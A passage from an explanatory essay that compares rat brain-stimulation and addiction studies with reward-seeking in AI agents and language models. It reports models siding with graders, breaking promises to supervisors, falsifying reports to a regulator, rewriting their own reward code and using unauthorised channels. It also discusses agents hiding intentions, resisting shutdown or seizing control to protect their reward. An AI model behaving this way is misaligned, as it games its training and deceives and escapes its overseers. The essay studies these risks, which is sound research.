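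*Physics of RL* also reports simulations in which the tasks differ and transfer depends on how similar they are. Reward-seeking again increased with the number of tasks, as long as it was advantageous on average and transferred at least as well as direct skill. Even if reward-seeking was rarer at the start, it could still take over when training was varied enough. The boundary between reward-seeking taking over and not taking over was roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, so each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the number of tasks required by about the same factor.

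Readers of the post raised two objections. The first was that skills unrelated to reward-seeking, such as arithmetic, also transfer between tasks. Varied training should strengthen careful reading, planning and debugging too, which would help a model do the tasks honestly. Whether it favors reward-seeking therefore depends on whether reward-seeking transfers better than these skills, and that has to be tested. The second objection was that if guessing what the grader will reward only helps a model that can already produce it, training might more easily improve that ability without adding the guessing.

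The post notes that penalties for long reasoning could discourage reward-seeking, since thinking about the grader makes the reasoning longer. It also assumes that the model can infer what the grader rewards. It presents its details as provisional, including the probably false assumption that learning to do a task directly does nothing to improve an attempt that also considers the grader.

The same prediction has since appeared in a more general theory, set out in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes quantitatively which pressures in training make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of training, greater variety favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. The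 researchers verified the framework on several training pipelines and models, which is good evidence that it tracks how traits spread. But even a correct account of the pressures doesn't show how large an advantage reward-seeking has in any real training run, or whether it has one.

### Giving a model opposite beliefs about its grader

To test any of this, researchers need to distinguish a reward-seeker from a model that does what its developers want, but the two usually act alike. Telling a model in the prompt what its grader prefers doesn't work well. Højmark and colleagues found that capable models often recognise such a statement as a test, and some then side with the user because they conclude that the real grader prefers this.

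Their solution was to change the model's beliefs beforehand. They wrote large numbers of false documents in the style of news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and trained the model on them as if they were ordinary reading. In one version of the documents, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in the Python language) while users prefer for-loops, which do the same job in more lines. A second copy of the same model read documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks. If *f* is the use of list comprehensions, the measure is

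$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader prefers it} - \text{rate of } f \text{ when the user prefers it}.$$

A model that uses comprehensions 70 per cent of the time in the first case and 20 per cent in the second has a gap of 50 points. A model that follows the user has a negative gap. A model that tends to use comprehensions in general, or uses them more because it has seen text about them, does so equally often in both cases, so its gap is zero.

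Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of one training run of o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks and three matters of style, the gap in the grader's favour trended upward during training, whether the opposing party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European regulation. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. The upward trend therefore seems to be specific to graders, since an improvement in absorbing documents should have widened all the gaps. The trend was stronger on some sets of tasks than on others.

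Using a for-loop is harmless. In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not then finish its task without it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
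|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure is based on about 300 attempts, so even the early gap is too large to be sampling error. The late model's rate of 87 per cent was close to its rate before it read any of the documents. The documents about finishing the task therefore added little, and the belief that the grader valued honesty changed the model's behaviour. The late model may already have believed that its graders cared mainly about finished work. The documents also lowered the early model's rate in both conditions, which Højmark and colleagues attribute to how much the documents discuss honesty and promises.

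The results were similar in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The model's written reasoning sometimes showed its motive. In another test, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray data indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. The model considered this in its reasoning and answered 4.

These experiments compare the same model before and after more training. They don't compare varied with narrow training, so the rise in the grader gap is evidence only about the amount of reinforcement learning. The toy model predicts a rise over time if thinking about the grader gives some advantage, but so does a simpler account in which reward-seeking grows slowly on any set of tasks, varied or not.

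### The attempt on Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026), an attempt by someone outside the original team to reproduce the effect, did not find it in Olmo 3. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

This was one person's project during a training course, and the null result could come from the fine-tuning as easily as from the model. If the documents didn't change what Olmo believed about its grader, its behaviour would not have changed either. It's also possible that Olmo's training was too short or too narrow to make it a reward-seeker, which would fit the theory, or that thinking about graders didn't help with its tasks. vigji released the code, the documents and every output, so others can check which explanation is right. So far, the evidence for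 a rise in reward-seeking comes from a single run of one company's model.

*Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) reports a related change between two versions of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, which had identical data at every stage. The later version had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, and it mentioned roughly twice as often that it might be undergoing an evaluation. Since the data were the same, greater variety in the data can't explain the increase.

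A model can detect that it is being graded and still do what the user asked rather than try to please the grader. Anthropic has found signs of such awareness in its own models. Højmark and colleagues recount that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. Anthropic reported that a later model, Fable 5, increasingly tracked whether its environment could be exploited, and that this could affect its behaviour.

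### What earlier hacking does to a model

A rat's history also includes its past drug use, and the counterpart in a model is training in which it got away with cheating. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained two open models to cheat on coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues gave both models the same contrasting documents as o3. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap in the grader's favour on list comprehensions rose from 33 points in the ordinary model to 86 in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15, and Redwood had also judged that this model learned cheating less thoroughly.

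The documents contained nothing about the exploits these models had learned, and list comprehensions are unrelated to cheating on tests. Learning a few exploits would not explain why a model changed its coding style to suit a grader, so the training apparently taught gpt-oss-120b something broader.

This evidence is somewhat circular, however. Højmark and colleagues tested the reward hackers partly to show that their method works. They assumed that accomplished hackers are likely to be reward-seekers, so the result can't also independently prove that assumption. As a separate check on the method, the team trained three more versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the favoured party every time.

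Højmark and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, and by Wang and colleagues, in which training on overt reward hacking made models misbehave more on prompts unlike anything in that training. An earlier Anthropic experiment, by Denison and colleagues in 2024, is the closest to reward tampering itself. They trained a model on a series of tasks with progressively worse exploits, beginning with telling users what they wanted to hear. The model then sometimes rewrote the code that computed its own reward, without being trained to. It did so in well under 1 per cent of trials, and it was far weaker than current models, but the result shows that tampering can develop from training on milder exploits.

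The Price equation gives a reason why training on a *series* of exploits might matter. Each exploit works in only one kind of task, but they all involve a readiness to pursue the score. A model trained on one exploit can do well by learning just that exploit, while a model trained on several may do better by learning the general readiness. If so, variety is most dangerous when many of the tasks have faulty graders, because thinking about the grader raises the score most in those tasks.

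The effect of learning to cheat also seems to depend on how the model interprets the cheating. In *inoculation prompting*, developers change the training instructions to permit the exploit. The model still learns to use it, but no longer learns to do something its developers have forbidden. Højmark and colleagues report that this partly prevents the spread to worse behaviour, although unwanted effects can remain. Rat experiments have no counterpart to this, because a rat can't be told that taking cocaine is allowed.

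Training a model to behave better afterwards may be less effective than it looks. Schoen and colleagues (2025), cited by Højmark and colleagues, found that their training against misbehaviour carried over to new situations significantly worse when the model had been more aware of its graders. A reward-seeker can respond to such training by changing what it thinks graders want in that setting while keeping its general aim.

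Past exposure seems to have mattered less in the rats that chose between cocaine and sweet water. But those rats got their cocaine from one lever in one box, so they had little opportunity to learn anything more general.

### Many cages with the same lever

Varied training resembles enriched housing only in part. The toys, company and space in an enriched cage are rewarding for different reasons, and a rat can't get all of these rewards by learning one behavior. A language model's tasks may be as different as chemistry and poetry, but each ends with a score. This is more like moving a rat every day to a new cage with new toys and companions but the same lever on the wall. The rat would have a rich life and also become very good at finding the lever.

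The prediction from enriched rearing therefore depends on what the training tasks reward and punish. Variety should weaken narrow habits, including narrow ways of cheating, when some of the tasks punish them. But it may strengthen reward-seeking if thinking about the grader earns reward on most tasks and transfers better than honest skill does. After more varied training, a model could use fewer of its old exploits but be more likely to tamper when it meets a new opportunity, and a designer who counted only the known exploits would wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

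None of the language-model experiments described above isolates the effect of training variety. The o3 and Olmo comparisons change how long a model trained, the arithmetic experiment changes how reliable a cue is, and Redwood's models differ from their originals in having learned to cheat. The CoinRun experiment isolates the effect of moving the coin, but its agent had no concept of a grader.

*Physics of RL* sketches an experiment that would come closer to answering this question. Researchers would give a model a slight tendency to think about reward, then train copies of it on one task, a few tasks or many. They would check whether a weaker initial tendency was enough to turn the copies trained on more tasks into reward-seekers. They could measure the outcome with Højmark and colleagues' documents, and add a new task in which the model could edit its own score.

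The total amount of training would have to stay the same, so a copy that divides its time among fifty tasks would get a fiftieth of the practice on each and would probably be worse at all of them. Models cheat more when they can't succeed honestly, so this copy might tamper more in the final test just because it was less skilled. The test would need tasks that every copy can do equally well.

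## Where the comparison between animals and learned agents fails

The animal research suggested three ways to reduce reward tampering: training the agent on more varied tasks, giving it better ways to earn reward, and adding a bonus for exploring. All three assume that an agent responds to reward roughly as a rat does, but some researchers doubt that trained agents seek reward at all. Even an agent that does seek reward doesn't get hungry and wasn't raised in a cage, and it might foresee far more than a rat can.

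### Does a program want its reward?

Rats stop pressing the lever soon after the brain stimulation stops, so they were evidently pressing for the stimulation. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that a trained program need not pursue its reward as the rats do. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button each time it puts litter in a bin. The training algorithm strengthens the computations the robot has just used to find and grip the litter. The robot may also have learned what the button does, but it has never been rewarded for acting on that knowledge, so training has not made it inclined to press the button. A robot that could predict the effects of pressing the button would even have a reason to avoid it, because pressing would train it to press again and the litter would stay on the floor.

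Turner compares selecting programs for high reward with evolution, which selected animals for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. Selecting for high reward also selects for whatever reliably goes with reward, such as tidying up.

The argument covers methods such as PPO, which trained Metoyer's agents, except when an agent happens to press the button early in training. That agent will press it more often afterwards, much as a rat does. Turner would therefore keep the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it does. Olds gave his rats access to the pedal before they could foresee its effect.

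Turner later revised part of the argument because language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers it more likely than in 2022 that a model could come to pursue reward for its own sake, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce this spontaneously. The original essay also acknowledged that a broad range of tasks might favour thinking about reward, since every task could strengthen it. *Physics of RL* later turned that idea into a model.

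Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about highly capable agents. Their agent has to infer its goal from its rewards. A University of Oxford article about the research, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, gives the example of an agent rewarded when its camera detects a smile. The reward could depend on people smiling or on the image on the camera. Both explanations fit everything the agent has seen, so it has a reason to test which is right, perhaps by gluing a photograph of a smiling person to the camera.

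Whether the experiment is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose honest work earns *r* per step, and the photograph earns 1 per step if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The agent gives it a probability *p* of working and has *N* steps left. If a failed attempt costs only one step's reward, the agent gains on average by trying when

$$pN(1-r) > (1-p)r.$$

To use invented numbers, if *p* is 0.1 and honest work earns *r* = 0.8, trying to tamper increases expected reward when more than 36 steps remain. If honest work earned 0.98, the threshold would rise to 441 steps. A better alternative to tampering therefore protects an agent with a short horizon but does little for one that plans far ahead.

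Some rational agents would not try the photograph. Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that judges each plan by the worst result predicted by any explanation it takes seriously. One of those explanations implies that the photograph earns little or nothing, so this agent leaves the camera alone.

Cohen defends the argument's six assumptions in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The agent must think of possible explanations at least as well as a person does, weigh what it would gain and lose by testing them, and have no strong bias against the explanation involving the camera. It must also lose little by testing, have enough possible actions to take control of its reward, and be able to outwit anyone who tries to stop it. Cohen accepts that an agent that had only ever seen chessboards might not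 meet the third assumption, because "reward comes from winning at chess" is a much simpler explanation than one involving a computer's memory.

Cohen also answers Turner directly, with the example of an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, the agent has to use its early rewards to work out what earns reward in each game, and then do that. Cohen concludes that an agent can't be extremely good at earning reward in general without trying to earn it. But a person can use the score to learn a game's rules and still not want points gained by cheating. The example shows that a capable agent must track its reward, but not that it would take reward by any means.

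*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a discussion of Turner's essay, includes one contributor's example of how a program can keep tracking reward after training ends. The program chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward during training. A simple network that receives no input learns to choose the left lever, and keeps choosing it even if the reward moves to the right lever after training. A network with a memory, which receives its past rewards as input, might choose left five more times, get nothing, and then switch to the right, although its parameters are frozen. The simple network is like the rats that pressed from habit for water they did not drink, while the network with a memory is more like a rat that gives up soon after the current stops.

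A language model usually receives no reward while in use, although test results in the text it reads can serve as a substitute. It is unclear what a reward-seeking model would do without reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) suggests that it might behave as if it were still in training, in case it is. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 increasingly sided with its grader, but that doesn't settle whether reward had become its goal, because their definition of reward-seeking includes both models that want a grader's approval for its own sake and models that use approval to protect some other aim.

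All this weakens the predictions about alternatives and novelty. In a deployed model, alternatives and novelty can affect behavior only through habits from training or through the model's expectations about what a grader wants. Those expectations may explain why giving models a way to call for a human reduced their cheating.

### How reward might edit desires

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might behave, takes a position between Turner's and Cohen's. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes the brain as a planner with desires, plus a simple process that edits those desires. When a reward is larger than the planner expected, the process makes whatever the planner was thinking about more desirable. The planner then pursues what it desires, which may or may not include reward.

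Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, in which an agent wants more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, in which it wants nothing else. Most people seem to have only the weak drive, perhaps because of how they learn to assign credit for rewards. Credit may go mainly to events just before an unexpected reward, which favours the sight of food over the reward signal itself. Whatever first predicts a reward also tends to keep the credit. For example, a child learns that sweets are rewarding, and years later learns that certain brain signals accompany the pleasure. By then the sweets already predict the reward, so it is no longer unexpected and the signals don't become desirable.

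In blocking, an animal that already expects a reward from one cue learns little about a second cue presented alongside it. Panlilio and colleagues found this effect in rats even when the reward was cocaine. It suggests that an agent that first learned to earn its reward by working would be slow to learn to prefer tampering, but only if tampering yields no more reward than the work. If the work yields 1 and a tampered score yields 10, the first successful tampering exceeds the expected reward by 9, and training can use that difference to reinforce tampering.

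Metoyer exposed agents to the goal early, but they kept dropping and picking up keys. Because those agents had no built-in planner, this result provides little evidence about Byrnes's theory.

In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes considers a planner that keeps learning as it works and whose reward comes from a button on a wall. The agent would need a few actual "hits" to want presses, and being told about the button would not be enough, just as people become addicted by taking drugs and not by hearing about them. Byrnes adds that anyone who wanted the button to control the agent should make other sources of reward, such as curiosity, much smaller, or they might outweigh it. This applies the enrichment prediction in reverse, weakening the alternatives to strengthen the pull of the button. For such an agent, both valuable alternatives and curiosity should therefore weaken the pull of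 a direct reward, provided they are large enough.

### Hunger, fatigue and instinct

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that an agent that finds an easy way to hack its reward "won't be inclined to stop". Even Olds's most persistent rat slept after 26 hours of self-stimulation. A program doesn't tire, though its run may end or someone may switch it off.

Hunger makes a bigger difference than tiredness, because it makes a neglected alternative more attractive. Byrnes suggests that when an animal is hungry, its hypothalamus makes any plan that seems likely to lead to food more desirable, without new learning. Suppose brain stimulation is worth 10 to a rat, and food is worth 4 at first but gains 1 for every hour without a meal. After six hours the two are equal, and soon afterwards the rat eats. A task worth 4 to a program normally stays at 4, however long the program neglects it.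 Hunger doesn't always win, as the rats that starved in short sessions show, but a program usually has nothing like hunger to bring it back to its task.

A designer could make the reward for a task grow the longer an agent neglects it. Metoyer's agents had needs that grew this way, but the button reset those needs, so pressing it both rewarded the agents and removed the pressure to do anything else.

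Saccharin did not replace heroin for rats, but a program's rewards usually add up to one number, so any task can replace tampering if the program's estimate of its value is high enough. The prediction about alternatives is therefore less reliable for programs than for animals when the alternative is worth less than tampering, and simpler when it is worth more.

Instincts also limit what we can learn about programs from animals and people. Turner suggests that people learn their values through reward, yet mostly don't try to maximise the reward signal in their brains. Cohen objects that people are not pure reward learners. For example, they feel attracted to others before any physical contact has rewarded them, and they find it pointless and rather disgusting to chew food and spit it out when they are full. If these inborn desires hold people back from wireheading, a program that got all its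 goals from reward would lack that protection.

Byrnes also treats inborn drives as important. A person with an addiction may want to stop wanting the drug because it conflicts with many other drives. An agent would not have this conflict if its designers had removed those other drives. Byrnes compares this to depression, in which music, company and curiosity lose their appeal. One remaining source of reward would then have no competition.

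A language model learns to imitate human writing before reinforcement learning begins, so its behaviour doesn't come from reward alone. This earlier training may give it something like competing aims, but nobody has shown that these restrain reward tampering the way hunger or the need for company restrains self-stimulation in animals.

### What a rich upbringing does to a body

Rats from enriched cages take less of a drug than isolated rats do, and differences in their stress response or brain chemistry might explain why. Training a learned agent on more varied tasks changes its parameters, but researchers have not established that this produces anything comparable to the physical changes in the rats.

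If company protects a young rat because isolation is stressful, the prediction about varied training has a serious problem. A program trained on only one task has not suffered from isolation, so adding chemistry problems or poems to its training would not relieve any stress.

The closest candidate for a model's equivalent of stress is the "desperate" pattern inside Claude, which increased cheating when Anthropic's researchers strengthened it. An experimenter could train copies of a model on narrower or wider ranges of tasks, then measure the pattern as each copy fails at the same impossible task. If varied training weakened the pattern and reduced cheating, that would suggest it affects models somewhat as enriched rearing affects rats. Without such a result, the rat experiments are a reason to investigate whether varied training reduces cheating, but hardly evidence that it does.

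### Finding a way to tamper

Olds gave his rats a lever, and Metoyer's experiments and *AIXIjs* likewise provide a ready-made shortcut to reward. A designer also needs to know whether an agent would find such a shortcut by itself.

Enrichment could have opposite effects on discovery. For an agent that acts at random, more actions make any particular shortcut harder to find. But a richer setting may also contain more shortcuts. Suppose each tool available to an agent has an independent 2 per cent chance of offering some way to tamper. With five tools, the chance of at least one opening is about 10 per cent. With fifty, it is

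$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64.$$

Extra tools may well give a coding agent access to the files that score it, whereas toys don't give a rat new ways to stimulate its own brain. This weakens the prediction about alternatives, because additions that give an agent more useful work can also give it more ways to cheat. It weakens the prediction about novelty even more, because an exploration bonus rewards the agent for investigating those new ways to cheat.

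Capable agents don't search at random. Cohen argues that anyone who claims an advanced agent can't find an easy way to tamper has to rule out every possible one. Turner replies, in effect, that the agent need not look for one. A person, for example, can know that cocaine is rewarding and never take it. The theorems that guarantee that a learner will find the most rewarding behaviour usually assume that it explores thoroughly, but a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

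The language-model experiments offer some support to both. Qwen and Kimi never found the answer file in Wordle unless the prompt gave its location, while OpenAI's agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and used it to organise an attack. A language model can also learn from text that test files are editable before it has edited one, whereas a rat has to press the lever to learn what it does.

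Redwood Research proposes an "honest test" that would come close to giving a model the rat's lever. Developers would offer the model real control over its parameters and training inside a sealed environment, tell it so, and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. The model would not have to discover the opportunity itself, but unlike Olds's rats, it would have to be persuaded that the opportunity was real. It might suspect that the developers would interrupt the test and train it to behave differently.

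### Protecting the lever

A rat can learn a maze to reach electrical brain stimulation and will cross a painful grid for it, but no one has shown that it can work out that the experimenter might remove the electrode next week and take steps to prevent it. A capable program might work out that its operators could cut off its reward, and act to stop them.

The University of Oxford article compares Cohen and colleagues' agent with a heroin addict whose mind remains clear. After covering its camera with a photograph, the agent could plan to keep the photograph there, and might eliminate anyone likely to remove it. More energy and stronger defences would always make its reward a little safer, so it would never have a reason to stop acquiring them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that even before tampering, the agent would have a reason to avoid shutdown and hide its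 intentions, and might behave well only to avoid suspicion.

An absence of tampering is therefore harder to interpret in an agent with foresight than in a rat. A rat that ignores a lever in favour of sugar water values the sugar water more at that moment, but a capable agent that does its task and leaves the scoring code alone may prefer the task or may be waiting for a safer opportunity to tamper. This problem affects any test of the three enrichment predictions, because they all concern how often tampering occurs. An enriched setting could appear to reduce tampering when the agent had only learned to wait.

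People addicted to drugs are a better comparison than rats here. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner describe a composite patient who begins using heroin and other drugs at 14, repeatedly returns home in tears asking for a place to sleep, and then leaves with the family's money and valuables. Such patients plan and deceive because they need help from people who don't want them to get the drug. But heavy drug use also tends to impair thinking, which limits the harm they can do, whereas a program doesn't become less capable by writing a high score into a file.

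How far ahead a reward-seeking program would plan depends on which rewards it seeks. Redwood Research considers a program that seeks only the reward for the current episode, the set of actions that share a reward. If the episode is one short coding task, seizing power would take too long to be worthwhile. The program would also gain little by concealing itself to protect rewards in later episodes, so developers would probably notice the problem early. If it treated months of work as a single episode, long-term plans could be worthwhile. Developers can influence how long an episode lasts, so this is a practical reply to the argument from foresight. Redwood also warns that training against the visible signs could produce models that are harder to detect.

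Foresight can also prevent tampering. A contributor to *Clarifying wireheading terminology* imagines a cleaning robot that uses its present values to judge each plan. Covering its camera would leave more litter on the floor, so the robot rejects that plan even though its measured reward would rise. Another contributor replies that this depends on what the robot values. A robot that wanted to keep its present values might even choose to tamper, since controlling the reward would stop further training from changing them. So better foresight does not necessarily make a program more likely to tamper, but it does make the program better at achieving its aims.

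### What carries over

Rewards compete in any learner that can't do two things at once and that does more of what has brought more reward. Rats and programs in training both fit that description, so the competition doesn't depend on having a body.

Both rats and Metoyer's agents also took less of a direct reward when more was required to get it. For a model in use, the closest equivalent is the effort of finding and carrying out a cheat, and models opened Wordle's answer file less often as it became harder to reach. This could happen without a model feeling effort as a rat does, because it may fail more often when a cheat takes more steps.

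Other parts of the comparison are mostly a matter of wording, such as calling a model "addicted" when it reuses a cheat that still earns reward. A program has no counterpart to withdrawal or satiation unless someone builds one. Calling a varied set of training tasks "enriched" also doesn't give it the effects of a better cage. If varied training makes models tamper less, the explanation will have to come from how training works, because several of the ways toys and cagemates may protect a rat depend on its having a body.
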